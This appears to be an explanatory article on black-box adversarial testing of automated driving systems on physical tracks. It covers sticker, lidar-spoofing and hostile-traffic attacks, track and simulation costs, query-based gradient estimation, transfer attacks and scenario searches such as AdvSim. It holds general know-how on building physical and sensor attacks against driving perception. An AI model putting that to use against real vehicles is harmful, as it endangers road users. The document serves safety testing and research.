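# Black-box adversarial testing of automated driving systems on physical test tracks

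## What does it mean to attack an automated driving system from outside?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole job of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Driverless taxis run on such systems. Driver assistance does only part of the job, such as keeping a car in its lane, while a person stays responsible for the rest. On the six-level scale used by the standards body SAE, levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, 2022).

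Makers can test their automated driving systems with full knowledge of how they work. Many outsiders also want to test these systems, but most cannot look inside them. In a black-box test, the tester uses only the system's inputs and visible behaviour, without access to its code, its internal signals or the weights of its neural networks (the numbers they learned in training). In an adversarial test, the tester chooses or adjusts the conditions to make the system fail. When a black-box adversarial test uses a real vehicle, every attempt takes track time, so the tester has to learn a lot from few runs.

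### From a stop sign to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Most automated driving systems handle the sign in four stages. In the sensing stage, cameras record images, radar and lidar (which times the return of laser pulses) measure distances, and satellite positioning and motion sensors measure the car's position and movement. In the perception stage, a neural network finds and labels the sign in each camera image, and a tracker links detections across images so the system doesn't lose the sign if the network misses it once. The planning stage predicts what nearby road users will do and chooses a path and speed, in this case slowing the car to a stop at the line. The control stage turns the plan into braking and steering commands and sends them over the car's internal network. Some systems instead use an "end-to-end" design, in which one network turns sensor data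 directly into commands.

An outsider can act almost exclusively at the start of this chain, by altering the sign, what the camera receives or delivers, or the traffic around the car. After that, the outsider can only watch whether the car brakes, when it does so, and where it stops.

Perception errors caused by an attack often disappear before they affect how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them along the path of an approaching car and fed the footage to four object detectors. They then simulated a car that missed the sign as often as the detectors had. The strongest attack hid the sign 71% of the time, yet in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the car cross the stop line. The tracker had always picked up the sign before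 the car came within its braking distance, which is about 15 m at 30 mph. One attack succeeded 53% of the time overall against one detector, but that detector still found the sign in 90% of images taken from 15 to 20 m, where a car at 30 mph still has room to stop.

The 71% also looks weaker because it is an average over nine distance bands from 4 to 45 m, and the detector could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 m. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the clean sign is about 66%. This does not make the chain safe, though. When the same researchers redesigned the attacks around braking distance, the rate of stop-line violations rose by around 70 percentage points.

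The system's memory is another obstacle to hiding a sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign recognition in four car models on sale in the United States, which is driver assistance and not an ADS. Such products commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the system might detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments and they are treated as independent (they are not quite, since successive images look alike), a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of working at all ten. A false sign that is detected only 10% of the time at each moment has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of being detected at least once.

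### Objects, sensor data and traffic

The oldest method is to alter an object in the scene. Attackers have put stickers on stop signs, pasted posters over whole signs, laid patches on the road surface to mislead lane detection, and placed odd-shaped objects where a lidar would misread them. The attacker needs no contact with the car, but the pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the camera's own limits. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on stickers for traffic signs, notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones for that reason. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, a misread sign leads to a broken traffic rule only in some scenes, and only if the car has no map data to fall back on.

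Attacks on sensor data change what the car detects without changing the scene. One form uses physical signals, such as timed laser pulses that create a ghost vehicle in the lidar's data, forged satellite signals that shift the car's estimated position, or sound that disturbs a motion sensor. Zhang and colleagues trace a lidar attack from the sensor through to the planner. A ghost close in front of the car should cause hard braking, but faking an object within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to create. The prediction step predicts that the ghost will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

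The other form is software that sits between the sensor and the driving system. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used such software on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. Their program altered each camera image or lidar scan and passed it on in time for the car to act on it, without changing the driving software. A controlled change like this is called a perturbation, and its adjustable strength is called its severity. The method is still black-box, but it requires access to the car's data network. A research group has this access on its own vehicle but would probably need the manufacturer's help to get it on a showroom car.

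Other road users can attack the system through hostile behaviour that it perceives correctly. A vehicle might cut in, brake for no reason, or drive in a way that misleads the prediction stage. It is very easy to design an unfair test of this kind. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 m to stop, so it will hit a dummy that slides out 8 m ahead whatever software is driving, unless there is room to swerve. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this false rejection and argue that many methods for generating dangerous scenarios commit it. They propose that even the hardest test must leave the vehicle at least one response within its physical abilities.

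### What the tester may look at

A white-box attacker knows the design and weights of the networks and can calculate, pixel by pixel, which change to an image would increase the error most. A black-box attacker has to search by trial and error, or build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. The distinction is not always sharp. Some radar attackers know the victim's waveform in advance, while others, as Zhang and colleagues describe, estimate it by listening to the radar for a while.

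Rival researchers use black-box methods because the products are closed. Wang, Xie and colleagues knew of no effective general way to reverse-engineer commercial sign recognition, so they built their attacks on public models and tried them on the cars. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. This may be due as much to the attacks as to the cars. An attacker with inside knowledge might have done far better, and a black-box tester has to consider that before calling a system robust.

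Regulators see more of a system than outside testers do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, the maker gives the approval authority a documentation package covering the system's functions, its input and output variables and an outline of the software architecture. The maker keeps some confidential analysis, which the authority can inspect on site. The authority then verifies the maker's claims through spot checks and tests. An outline of the architecture is not detailed enough to calculate a pixel-by-pixel attack, however, and on a track the authority's testers observe the car's behaviour as any other tester would. An auditor working without the maker's cooperation has even less information. Behavioural testing still has some advantage, since it does not depend on the maker's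 account of its own product and the same test can be used on several makers' vehicles.

### Rain and malice

Testing a driving system against bad weather uses much of the same method as testing it against a deliberate attack. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 72 perturbations, including fog, snow, sun glare, blur and sensor noise, none of which was designed by an attacker to defeat a particular network. For lidar in bad weather they used a formula from optics, in which a point at distance *d* survives with probability e^(−α*d*) and α sets the severity. At α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points at 10 m survive and 37% of those at 50 m. The tester picks a value of α, runs the car, records whether it failed and picks another value. The procedure is nearly the same when the tester varies the size of a sticker or the brightness of a projector instead. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella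 (2021) ran the same trials with both image corruptions and deliberate attacks, on a 1:16 scale car and its simulated twin.

A failure caused by an attack has to be judged differently from one caused by natural conditions. If a car fails in heavy fog, testers need to ask how often such fog occurs where the car will drive. If a sticker makes it fail, how often that pattern occurs naturally doesn't matter, because someone who wants the failure will make the sticker on purpose. Testers should instead ask how much skill, money and luck the attack takes.

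### Where the tests take place

Testers work in six settings, listed here roughly in order of realism.

| Setting | What is real | Does the driving change what the system senses next? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Old sensor recordings | No |
| Simulation | The driving software, or part of it | Yes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer | Only if a simulator supplies the data |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A moving car and some of its inputs | Yes |
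| Closed track | Car, road and sensors; dummies or hired drivers as traffic | Yes |
| Public road | Everything, other people included | Yes |

The last column matters because a wrong steering command on recorded data doesn't affect the next image, which the camera has already taken. On the road, the same error moves the car, so the view shifts and the next command starts from a worse position. In the tests on the Passat, one blur-type filter produced an average steering error of only 0.10 on recorded images, where the worst perturbation scored 2.66, but it still led to a collision after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced eight times the filter's error on the recordings, yet the car completed its route at the highest severity.

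The order is only rough. Lambertenghi and colleagues replayed recordings on the car's own computer, a setup with more realistic hardware than simulation but less realistic feedback. They did this to check whether each perturbation could run as fast as the sensors produced data, which for the camera meant 33 milliseconds per image. They ran their vehicle-in-the-loop tests on a public street, so where the car drives is a separate choice from how artificial its inputs are. Terminology also varies, and Stocco and colleagues use "hardware-in-the-loop" for a real vehicle on a real road.

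Control generally falls as realism rises. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) ran dummies and target vehicles at a French proving ground. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, they rate simulation high on control and efficiency but low on fidelity, and tracks as much more faithful but less efficient. They also warn that fixed, repeatable track tests with little variety encourage makers to tune their systems to the test. An adversarial tester, who adjusts conditions in response to what the car does, is harder to prepare for. UN News (2026) reported that new global regulations require makers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

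### Pass and fail

A run is one execution of a test case, and it ends in a verdict. Failures include collisions and lane departures. For a stop sign, Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the car went past the stop line. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted failures into collision, leaving the road on a straight, turning too little in a bend, turning too much, and steering so erratically at the start that the run could not begin.

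Pass/fail verdicts like these don't record how close a car came to failing, so a car that misses a pedestrian by 5 cm passes along with one that stops 10 m short. Two continuous measures capture the difference. Time to collision is the distance to another object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car at 15 m/s that is 30 m from a stationary truck has 2 seconds. Its minimum over a run shows how near the car came to a collision. The measure assumes constant speeds, and it misses the danger when two cars travel one metre apart at the same speed, because they have no finite time to collision. Lateral deviation, or cross-track error, is the sideways distance between the car and a reference line. Stocco and colleagues took the centre of the road as zero and the lane borders as ±2, and declared the car off the road beyond 2.22. For the Passat, the reference line came from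 three undisturbed drives.

A car can complete its route and still score badly on such measures. With one contrast adjustment at full severity, the Passat finished its route, but its steering changed from one command to the next by nearly five times as much as under the gentlest perturbation.

Regulation often leaves the thresholds for someone else to set. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which reports on the UN's vehicle-regulation sessions, the drafts of the new UN rules relied more on safety management, a safety case (the maker's structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Thresholds can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a green light and can drive through without changing speed. The car passes, but the test doesn't show whether it would have behaved well or recklessly if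 it had needed to respond to the light.

### Declared conditions and measured limits

The manufacturer decides the conditions in which its system is supposed to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). The EU regulation lists rain, snow, fog, time of day, light and road markings among the conditions that the system must recognise. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, it must bring itself to a safe stop.

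An operational limit is the measured severity at which the system stops driving acceptably, at a stated failure probability. An example is fog in which the car overruns the stop line in one run out of ten. The probability is necessary because the same car does not behave the same way every time in the same fog. In the Passat tests, the car completed its route under simulated sun glare at severity 2 and failed at 3, 4 and 5, always by turning too little in a bend. These results place the limit between 2 and 3, but one run per level is too few to estimate a failure probability.

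If the measured limit for fog lies well outside the ODD, the maker has left a margin. If it lies inside, the declaration is wrong, which is perhaps the most useful thing an outsider can establish without seeing any code. The car is not expected to keep driving beyond the ODD, so a prompt, safe stop there counts as correct behaviour. Measured limits for deliberate attacks cannot be compared with the ODD in this way. Li and colleagues place malicious attacks outside nominal operation altogether, and there is no declared limit for stickers or laser power.

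## Why is an attack cheap to test in simulation and costly on a track?

A tester has to repeat runs at several severities to measure an operational limit, and needs many more runs to search for unknown weaknesses. An extra run takes a little computer time in simulation, but on a track it costs roughly $270 at one American site's published prices, because each run needs the site, the cars and the crew. Simulation also has a large cost, but most of it comes before the first run.

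### The bill for a day

Mcity is a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. According to Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track*, nonmember companies have paid $8,652 a day for the whole track since November 2025. Suppose a tester brings an automated car and its safety driver, and hires a technician, one of Mcity's cars to act as traffic, and a driver for that car. At ten minutes per run, the tester gets 48 runs in an eight-hour day.

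| Item, for one eight-hour day | Member rate | Non-member rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole track | $4,506 | $8,652 |
| Mcity car acting as traffic | $918 | $1,760 |
| Driver for that car | $680 | $1,304 |
| Technician | $680 | $1,304 |
| Total | $6,784 | $13,020 |
| Cost per run | $141 | $271 |

Startups, government agencies and outside universities pay the member rate, so an academic lab pays about half what a non-member auditing firm would for the same runs. The bill excludes the tester's own staff, instruments and insurance. High Plains Raceway's *2026 Track Rental Rates* gives a budget figure of $1,300 a day for $5 million of liability insurance.

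Racing circuits such as High Plains are a possible substitute when a test needs only a stretch of tarmac. Their prices vary widely. High Plains charges $5,500 for a weekday, Balaton Park Circuit's *2025 Price List* gives €19,850 for a weekday, and Hockenheimring's *Preisliste Erprobungsfahrten 2026* (2025) gives €1,100 per vehicle per day for test drives, before tax. Safety cover adds a lot, bringing eight hours at High Plains to $9,320 with insurance, an ambulance and the nine marshals needed to cover the whole circuit. Balaton's day includes an hour's lunch break, and the same break at Mcity would cut the 48 runs to 42.

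The vehicle can cost more than the site. *B-ROVERette*, a University of Michigan technology-licensing notice, puts the price of full-scale research vehicles at $200,000 or more. The notice promotes a 1:10-scale model as the affordable alternative, so its figure is unlikely to be an underestimate. If the car has no other use, $200,000 works out to $200 per run over 1,000 runs, or $4,000 per run over 50. A tester can buy an ordinary production car instead, but that will usually mean testing driver assistance rather than an ADS.

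To represent other road users, testers also need driving robots, which steer and brake a car along an exact path, and robotic platforms, which carry soft dummies of cars and pedestrians. Prices are hard to find; AB Dynamics' product page, *Driving robots*, offers only a quote on request. Some of the expense probably comes from complexity. *Development of a Computer-Less Robotic Platform for ADAS Testing* (2025) describes pedestrian carriers that typically need satellite positioning, a communications network and tuning, and presents a simpler robot for basic straight-line tests. A dummy that has to react to the car would still need the more complex carrier.

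Soft targets save money on damage. The Soft Car 360, a dummy hatchback, withstands repeated impacts, and *Why ADAS crash test targets are a soft touch* (Crosse, 2025) presents such targets as a way to test without wrecking thousands of vehicles. But they protect the car only when it hits the target. An attack that steers the car off the road can still destroy it unless the safety driver takes over in time.

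### Set-up, reset and weather

The ten minutes per run are realistic only if little goes wrong. *A Test Track Comparison of the Global Vehicle Target (GVT)* (Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports how long crews took to reassemble a soft car. Five people took 6.1 to 7.7 minutes, and three people took 7.9 to 10.1. If the robotic platform also had to restart, the gap between trials was closer to 20 minutes, regardless of crew size.

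This delay affects adversarial testers most, because they are trying to cause collisions. If half of the runs end in a collision and take 20 minutes, and the rest take 10, the average run takes 15 minutes. Testers can then complete 32 runs a day instead of 48, and the cost per run rises from $271 to $407.

Preparation takes much longer than any of this. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers at ten companies. Two developers said that setting up scenarios at a proving ground often took between two weeks and a month. A tester may therefore spend weeks preparing for a single day of runs.

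Waiting for natural weather adds idle days. Mcity requires three business days' notice to cancel a short booking, and after that it charges for any time it can't rebook. Bookings of four days or more require three weeks' notice, which is well beyond the range of a fog forecast. If usable fog appears on one booked day in five, each day of fog testing costs five days' track hire, or $43,260 at the non-member rate.

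Some tracks can produce bad conditions instead of waiting for them. The Pingshan track in Shenzhen, China, has rain and fog areas and street lamps with adjustable brightness, according to *这座试验场，让“聪明的车”开上“智慧的路”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 央广网. Testers can also avoid the wait by adding fog to the sensor data in software, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did on their Passat.

### Owning the track

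A company that tests all year may prefer to buy a track. Vanek (2026), in *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds*, reported that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had paid $220 million for nearly 5,500 acres of former Chrysler proving grounds in Arizona. The site has a 115-acre city course, a freeway course and a four-mile oval (Electrek, *Waymo buys Apple’s abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M*, 2026). Waymo's stated plans for it include driving without a human driver, motion-control tests and staff training, but not attack testing.

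Waymo can resell the land, so the $220 million overstates what it spends on testing. Apple bought the same site for $125 million in 2021 and made $95 million on the sale. A fairer measure is the return Waymo gives up on the money. At an assumed 5% a year, that is $11 million, or $44,000 for each of 250 working days, before staff costs. Five days at Mcity would cost about as much as one day at the Arizona site, but the Arizona site is big enough to run many tests at once. The price is reasonable for a company with close to 4,000 vehicles, but far more than an outside auditor could afford.

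Other developers use shared tracks, such as the Pingshan site, which covers 43 hectares and has more than 200 test scenes. Since it opened, it has hosted more than 16,200 vehicle visits from over 50 brands and 189,000 km of test driving. Much of this appears to be testing of driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking. The average visit includes under 12 km of driving, which takes about 14 minutes at 50 km/h, so vehicles probably spend most of a visit not driving. In 2020 alone, Waymo drove over five times as far on public roads as all vehicles have driven at Pingshan, according to the California figures that Lou and colleagues cite.

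### What simulation saves, and what it needs first

A simulated crash damages nothing. The software resets every car to its starting position, nobody has to stand by, and a tester with 100 computers can do 100 runs at once. These savings matter because most runs cause no failure. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites results for an earlier search tool that caused about one failure in every 20 simulated runs. At the same rate on Mcity's track, each failure would cost about $5,400 and take more than three hours.

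Someone has to build the simulator first, though. Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025), in *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels*, a talk from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), call the move to simulation inevitable because road testing is so slow and costly. But they say engineers have to model each lidar, radar and camera, build the 3D surroundings, and collect map and traffic data. Engineers must then check the models against reality and show that the simulation tools are reliable enough for safety work. As of their talk in November 2025, regulation contained no concrete requirements for these steps, so a developer could not know in advance how much checking would be enough.

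Some simulation software is free, including DLR's toolchain and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. Neither comes with a validated model of a particular car and its sensors. Validating a model requires comparing it with real drives, so some of the simulation budget goes on track time. Each new scenario also takes labour. Lou and colleagues count 258 lines of code for a simple cut-in written in OpenSCENARIO, a common format for describing traffic situations. Of the developers they surveyed, 65% found the simulators' scenario tools cumbersome.

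Outside testers face a more basic obstacle because they need a copy of the driving software to run in the simulator, and the maker of a closed product has little reason to supply one. They can test an open driving system instead, but the result then applies to a different system. They can also connect the computer from a purchased car to the simulator, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, if they can work out its data format. However, 100 parallel runs would need 100 such computers. Cheap mass simulation is therefore mostly open to makers, researchers working on open systems, and auditors whom the maker helps.

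### Ten thousand runs, or fifty

Suppose a search for a successful attack needs 10,000 runs, with ten minutes for each run on the track and one minute in simulation.

| Runs needed | One track | One simulator | 100 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 208 eight-hour days | 7 days, day and night | 100 minutes |
| 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 minute |

The search would occupy the track for about ten months of working days and cost $2.7 million at non-member rates. If half of the runs ended in collisions that required the slow reset, it would take 313 days and cost about $4.1 million. The simulators use 167 hours of computer time, which would cost about $830 at an assumed $5 per machine-hour.

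Simulation is 1,000 times faster here because each run is ten times shorter and 100 simulators run in parallel. Running in parallel works only when a run can start before the others have finished. If the tester picks each severity after seeing the previous result, only one of the 100 simulators can run at a time, and the search takes a week. Many search methods can run partly in parallel. A genetic algorithm, for example, tries a batch of tests, keeps the most dangerous and varies them to make the next batch. It can use all the simulators within a batch, but each batch has to finish before the next can start.

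With 50 runs the track becomes affordable. The search takes slightly more than one working day, and since Mcity hires out half days, the tester would book a day and a half for about $19,500. Simulating the runs would cost about $4, but the saving would no longer cover the cost of a new simulator. If building and checking one costs $500,000 (an assumed figure, since budgets vary so much), it pays for itself after about 1,800 track runs. Over 50 runs, it would cost $10,000 a run. A tester who already has a checked simulator should use it, but one who doesn't may do better to go straight to the track with a method that needs few runs.

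At this scale, the length of each run also matters less. Even if half of the 50 runs hit the target, the driving takes 12.5 hours, while the preparation takes two weeks or more. A tester therefore saves more time by reusing one scenario for many attacks than by speeding up the resets.

### When simulation is slow

One minute per run is optimistic for some simulators. Naziri and Stocco note that a single test can take several minutes. They kept their own tests short by using only clips of the risky moments in longer drives, but clips meant to last six seconds still took 15 on average because the simulated cars waited at traffic lights or got stuck. Identical tests sometimes gave different results, so they ran every test three times. Their 34,416 runs took about 215 hours of computing. Trying variations at every second of every drive took about 43 days for just one of their two driving systems.

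Generating realistic sensor data slows the simulation further. To produce a convincing camera image, the simulator must calculate how light reaches each visible surface, including shadows, reflections and glare. For lidar, it must trace each laser pulse, and for radar, it must follow waves that can bounce off several objects before they return. It repeats these calculations many times per simulated second for every sensor. Most of the developers in the survey by Lou and colleagues worked on systems with at least three types of sensor.

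Simulating one minute of driving for a car with eight cameras, each taking 30 images a second, requires 14,400 images. If one graphics processor renders each image in 50 milliseconds, the run takes 12 minutes, longer than the track run in the example above. The 10,000-run search would need 2,000 machine-hours, or 20 hours on 100 machines. That is still quick, but at $5 per machine-hour it costs $10,000, 12 times the earlier figure, and simulating the lidar and radar would add to it. If the test includes a real onboard computer, the tester also has to render the images as fast as the car's cameras would supply them, which takes more processors.

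A tester can avoid rendering only for some attacks. For hostile traffic, the simulator can give the planning software a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds instead of images. If the driving system accepts such a list, runs can go much faster than real time. A sticker, a projected image or fog acts on the perception stage, which an object list bypasses. These attacks need detailed sensor data, so they benefit least from faster simulation.

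Simulation can also be too slow. A developer told Lou and colleagues that his company had planned 20,000 km of simulated driving and found that it took too long even at five times real speed. At an average of 50 km/h, that would be 80 hours on one machine, presumably for each new version of the software. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million hours of ordinary driving takes at least ten million hours of testing, or about 1,141 years for one vehicle. Adversarial testing needs far fewer runs, but it can't measure the failure rate in ordinary driving because its conditions are deliberately hard.

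### How developers choose

Besides interviewing ten developers, Lou and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had worked on automated driving. Of the survey respondents, 87% had tested in simulation and 57% in the real world, whereas all ten interviewees tested in the real world and only five in simulation. The results probably differ because every interviewee worked at a driving company, while 54% of the respondents were at research institutes, where fewer people have access to a test vehicle. The survey percentages are a rough guide at best, because only about 5% of the people contacted answered, and the survey dates from 2022.

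Lou and colleagues report that 89% of respondents had run specific scenarios at a proving ground, which must mean 89% of the 57% who had tested real vehicles. They mostly tested everyday driving. Lane changes were the most common scenario, at 76%, while 44% had tested in rain, 28% had tested emergency braking and 21% had tested collisions. The tests closest to an attack are therefore the ones that developers least often run with real cars. Collision tests were more common in simulation, which two interviewees said they preferred for dangerous situations.

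Developers gave two main reasons for using simulation. Just over half of the respondents said it could cover rare situations that are expensive to set up in reality, and a similar share used it to replay recorded drives on new versions of their software. Testing every small code change on a real car would take too long. Developers paid less attention to system latency, the delay before the car responds, in simulation because the simulated car has no hardware delays. An attack that works by slowing the system could therefore go unnoticed until someone tries it on real hardware.

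Developers worried less about the cost and speed of testing than about finding rare and unexpected situations. In the survey, 63% rated finding such situations as important or very important, compared with 48% for faster testing, the lowest of the four needs. One interviewee's team discovered on California highways that its system had trouble detecting lane lines at sunset, which nobody had foreseen when they designed their track scenarios. Teams usually looked for such problems by driving more miles on public roads, but smaller companies often lacked the vehicles and permits to do so.

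## How is an attack built without seeing inside the system?

An outside tester can build an attack by trial and error, by developing it on another model, or by searching through traffic situations in a simulator until the system fails. All three methods take far more trials than a track budget allows, so testers do most of the work in software.

### Repeated queries

White-box attackers work from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each input value changes. A black-box tester can estimate it by trial. Let *x* be the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and let *L*(*x*) be a score that rises as the system's output gets worse. The tester increases one value by a small amount *h*, leaves the others alone and queries the system again. The estimated slope for value *i* is

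∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x*)] / *h*

where *e*ᵢ means that only value *i* changes. If the score rises from 0.100 to 0.103 when *h* is 0.01, the slope is 0.3, and increasing that value helps the attack. The tester does this for every value, moves all of them slightly in the direction that raises the score, and starts again from the new image.

This finite-difference method needs *n* + 1 queries for an input with *n* values. A more accurate version measures on both sides of the starting point, [*L*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*, and needs 2*n*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a count of 120,001 queries for one image, or 240,000 for the two-sided version. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated 536,406 two-sided queries for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image. At 20 milliseconds per query, one step of the attack would take three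 hours of computing, and an attack may take hundreds of steps. On Mcity's track, at ten minutes and $271 per run, even 120,001 queries would take 2,500 working days and cost about $32.5 million.

Attackers have found ways to use fewer queries. Chen and colleagues updated a few pixels at a time, starting with the ones that mattered most, and their attack worked about as well as a leading white-box attack. A common alternative, which *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes, shifts every value at once in a random direction *u*:

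*g* = [*L*(*x* + *μu*) − *L*(*x*)] / *μ* × *u*

Here *μ* sets the size of the shift. Two queries now give an estimate, however many values the input has. The estimate is very rough because it measures the slope in only one of a huge number of directions, so the attacker has to take many rough steps or average many estimates.

The tester can also vary fewer things. Fog density, sun height and sticker size are three values, so the one-sided formula needs four runs.

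All of these formulas need a score that responds to small changes. Many systems return only a label, such as "stop sign", and a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the label. Both queries then give the same answer, and the estimated slope is zero. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) attacked a traffic-sign classifier that returned only its top label. It tried to make the classifier mistake each type of sign for every other type, and found a digital attack for 92% of the pairs, with an average of 566 queries. That is few for this kind of attack, but 566 track runs would still take 12 working days and cost about $153,000.

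### Attacks built on a substitute

A tester who cannot query the target can attack a substitute, a model they own or can download. They have full access to the substitute, so they can calculate its gradient directly. They then try the finished attack on the real system. How well it still works there, called transfer, depends on whether the two models make similar mistakes, which is plausible if they learned from similar images. If the target accepts queries, the tester can also train the substitute to imitate the target's answers.

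This method suits track testing because building the attack uses no track time, and the real vehicle needs only a few runs per finished attack. But transfer is unreliable even between research models. The stickers in *The Outline of Deception* fooled other sign classifiers up to 74% of the time, but stickers built on three of the four models transferred poorly to the fourth, possibly because of its different architecture. Transfer to products can be much worse. In the original papers, the attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues later tried on commercial cars had succeeded between research models 51.6% of the time on average. Only two of the 30 combinations worked on the cars.

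When a transferred attack fails, the tester also learns little about how to improve it. The failure doesn't show whether the pattern nearly worked or had no effect.

### Searching through traffic situations

A tester can alter the situation instead of the pixels, for example by changing the path of a nearby van or the position of a parked car. This reduces the number of adjustable values from hundreds of thousands to perhaps a few dozen. The tester runs each situation in a simulator, scores how close the system came to failing, and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

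Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next situation to test. Evolutionary search includes the genetic algorithms described earlier. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a score for each untried situation and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the next run tests a situation that looks dangerous or whose prediction is very uncertain. Reinforcement learning trains a software-controlled road user by rewarding it when the system under test comes closer to failure. Training takes many practice drives, but the trained road user can react to the car during a run.

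### AdvSim

In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues searched for dangerous paths that another vehicle might take. They began with six-second scenes from real drives in North American cities, choosing moments when the automated car had to interact with other traffic. In each scene, they changed one nearby vehicle's path by adjusting its acceleration and curvature at each time step.

Two restrictions kept the changes realistic. The vehicle had to follow a "bicycle model", a simplified description of how a steered vehicle moves, so it could not slide sideways or turn on the spot. It also could not hit other road users or move in a way that would have caused a collision with the human driver in the original recording. The automated car therefore always had at least one collision-free path, which is the kind of fairness that Li and colleagues ask for.

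Moving a vehicle also changes what the lidar would have recorded. The researchers removed the vehicle's laser points from the recording, filled in the background behind it, added simulated points at its new position and deleted the points it now hid. They gave the edited data to the driving system, which planned the next five seconds. They scored the plan and used the score to choose the next path.

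They tested four research systems. One used imitation learning to copy human driving directly. The other three, NMP, PLT and P3, also detected other road users and predicted their movements. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within five seconds.

| System | Unaltered scenes | Scenes built against this system | Scenes built against P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
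| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 24.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 22.2% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

On average, the altered paths raised the collision rate from 13.9% to 32.8%. The last column shows that scenes can transfer too. P3 had the fewest collisions in ordinary scenes, and scenes that made it collide also caused collisions for the other systems. Scenes built against the imitation-learning system, the weakest in ordinary traffic, transferred badly. They produced collisions in 9.5% of cases for PLT and 6.8% for P3, fewer than the unaltered scenes did. A tester who has to use a substitute should probably choose a strong one.

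The high collision rates may overstate the risk for a real car because the test was open-loop. Each system planned once, and the researchers played out that plan for five seconds without letting the system revise it. A car on the road replans continually and could avoid some of these collisions. Rates were also high in unaltered scenes, which suggests that the open-loop setup contributed to the collisions, although the researchers' choice of scenes with a lot of interaction may also have raised the rates.

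*AdvSim* also compared search methods on P3.

| Search method | Queries per scene | Scenes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Gradient estimation (NES) | 400 | 19.1% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |

Bayesian optimisation did best with the fewest queries. The researchers attribute this to the small number of adjustable values and to a score that jumps instead of changing smoothly, which makes slopes hard to estimate. Adding more hostile vehicles didn't help much. The collision rate fell from 33.5% with two altered vehicles to 26.9% with five, perhaps because the search had more values to adjust and fewer workable combinations to choose from.

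Even 75 queries are a lot to run on a test track. One search would take 12.5 hours of driving and cost about $20,000, and fewer than 30% of searches would end in a collision.

### Bins, benches and trees

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, tested whether bins, benches, trees and hydrants could confuse a driving system while standing where such objects normally stand. They moved these objects without changing the traffic. They turned Singapore's street and planting guidelines, along with advice from waste companies, into 12 placement rules. For example, a tree has to be at least 3 m from a lamp post, and a bin cannot block a footpath. When they placed seven objects at random, only 1.6% of the layouts followed all the rules, so their program discarded any layout that broke one.

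The score measured how close the car came to breaking a traffic law. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car's top speed in a run is 90 km/h, the score is 10. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. The program ran a layout, then changed its objects one at a time and ran each new version. It divided the change in score by the change in the layout and continued from the object with the largest effect. This uses the same finite-difference idea, but each query requires a whole simulated drive.

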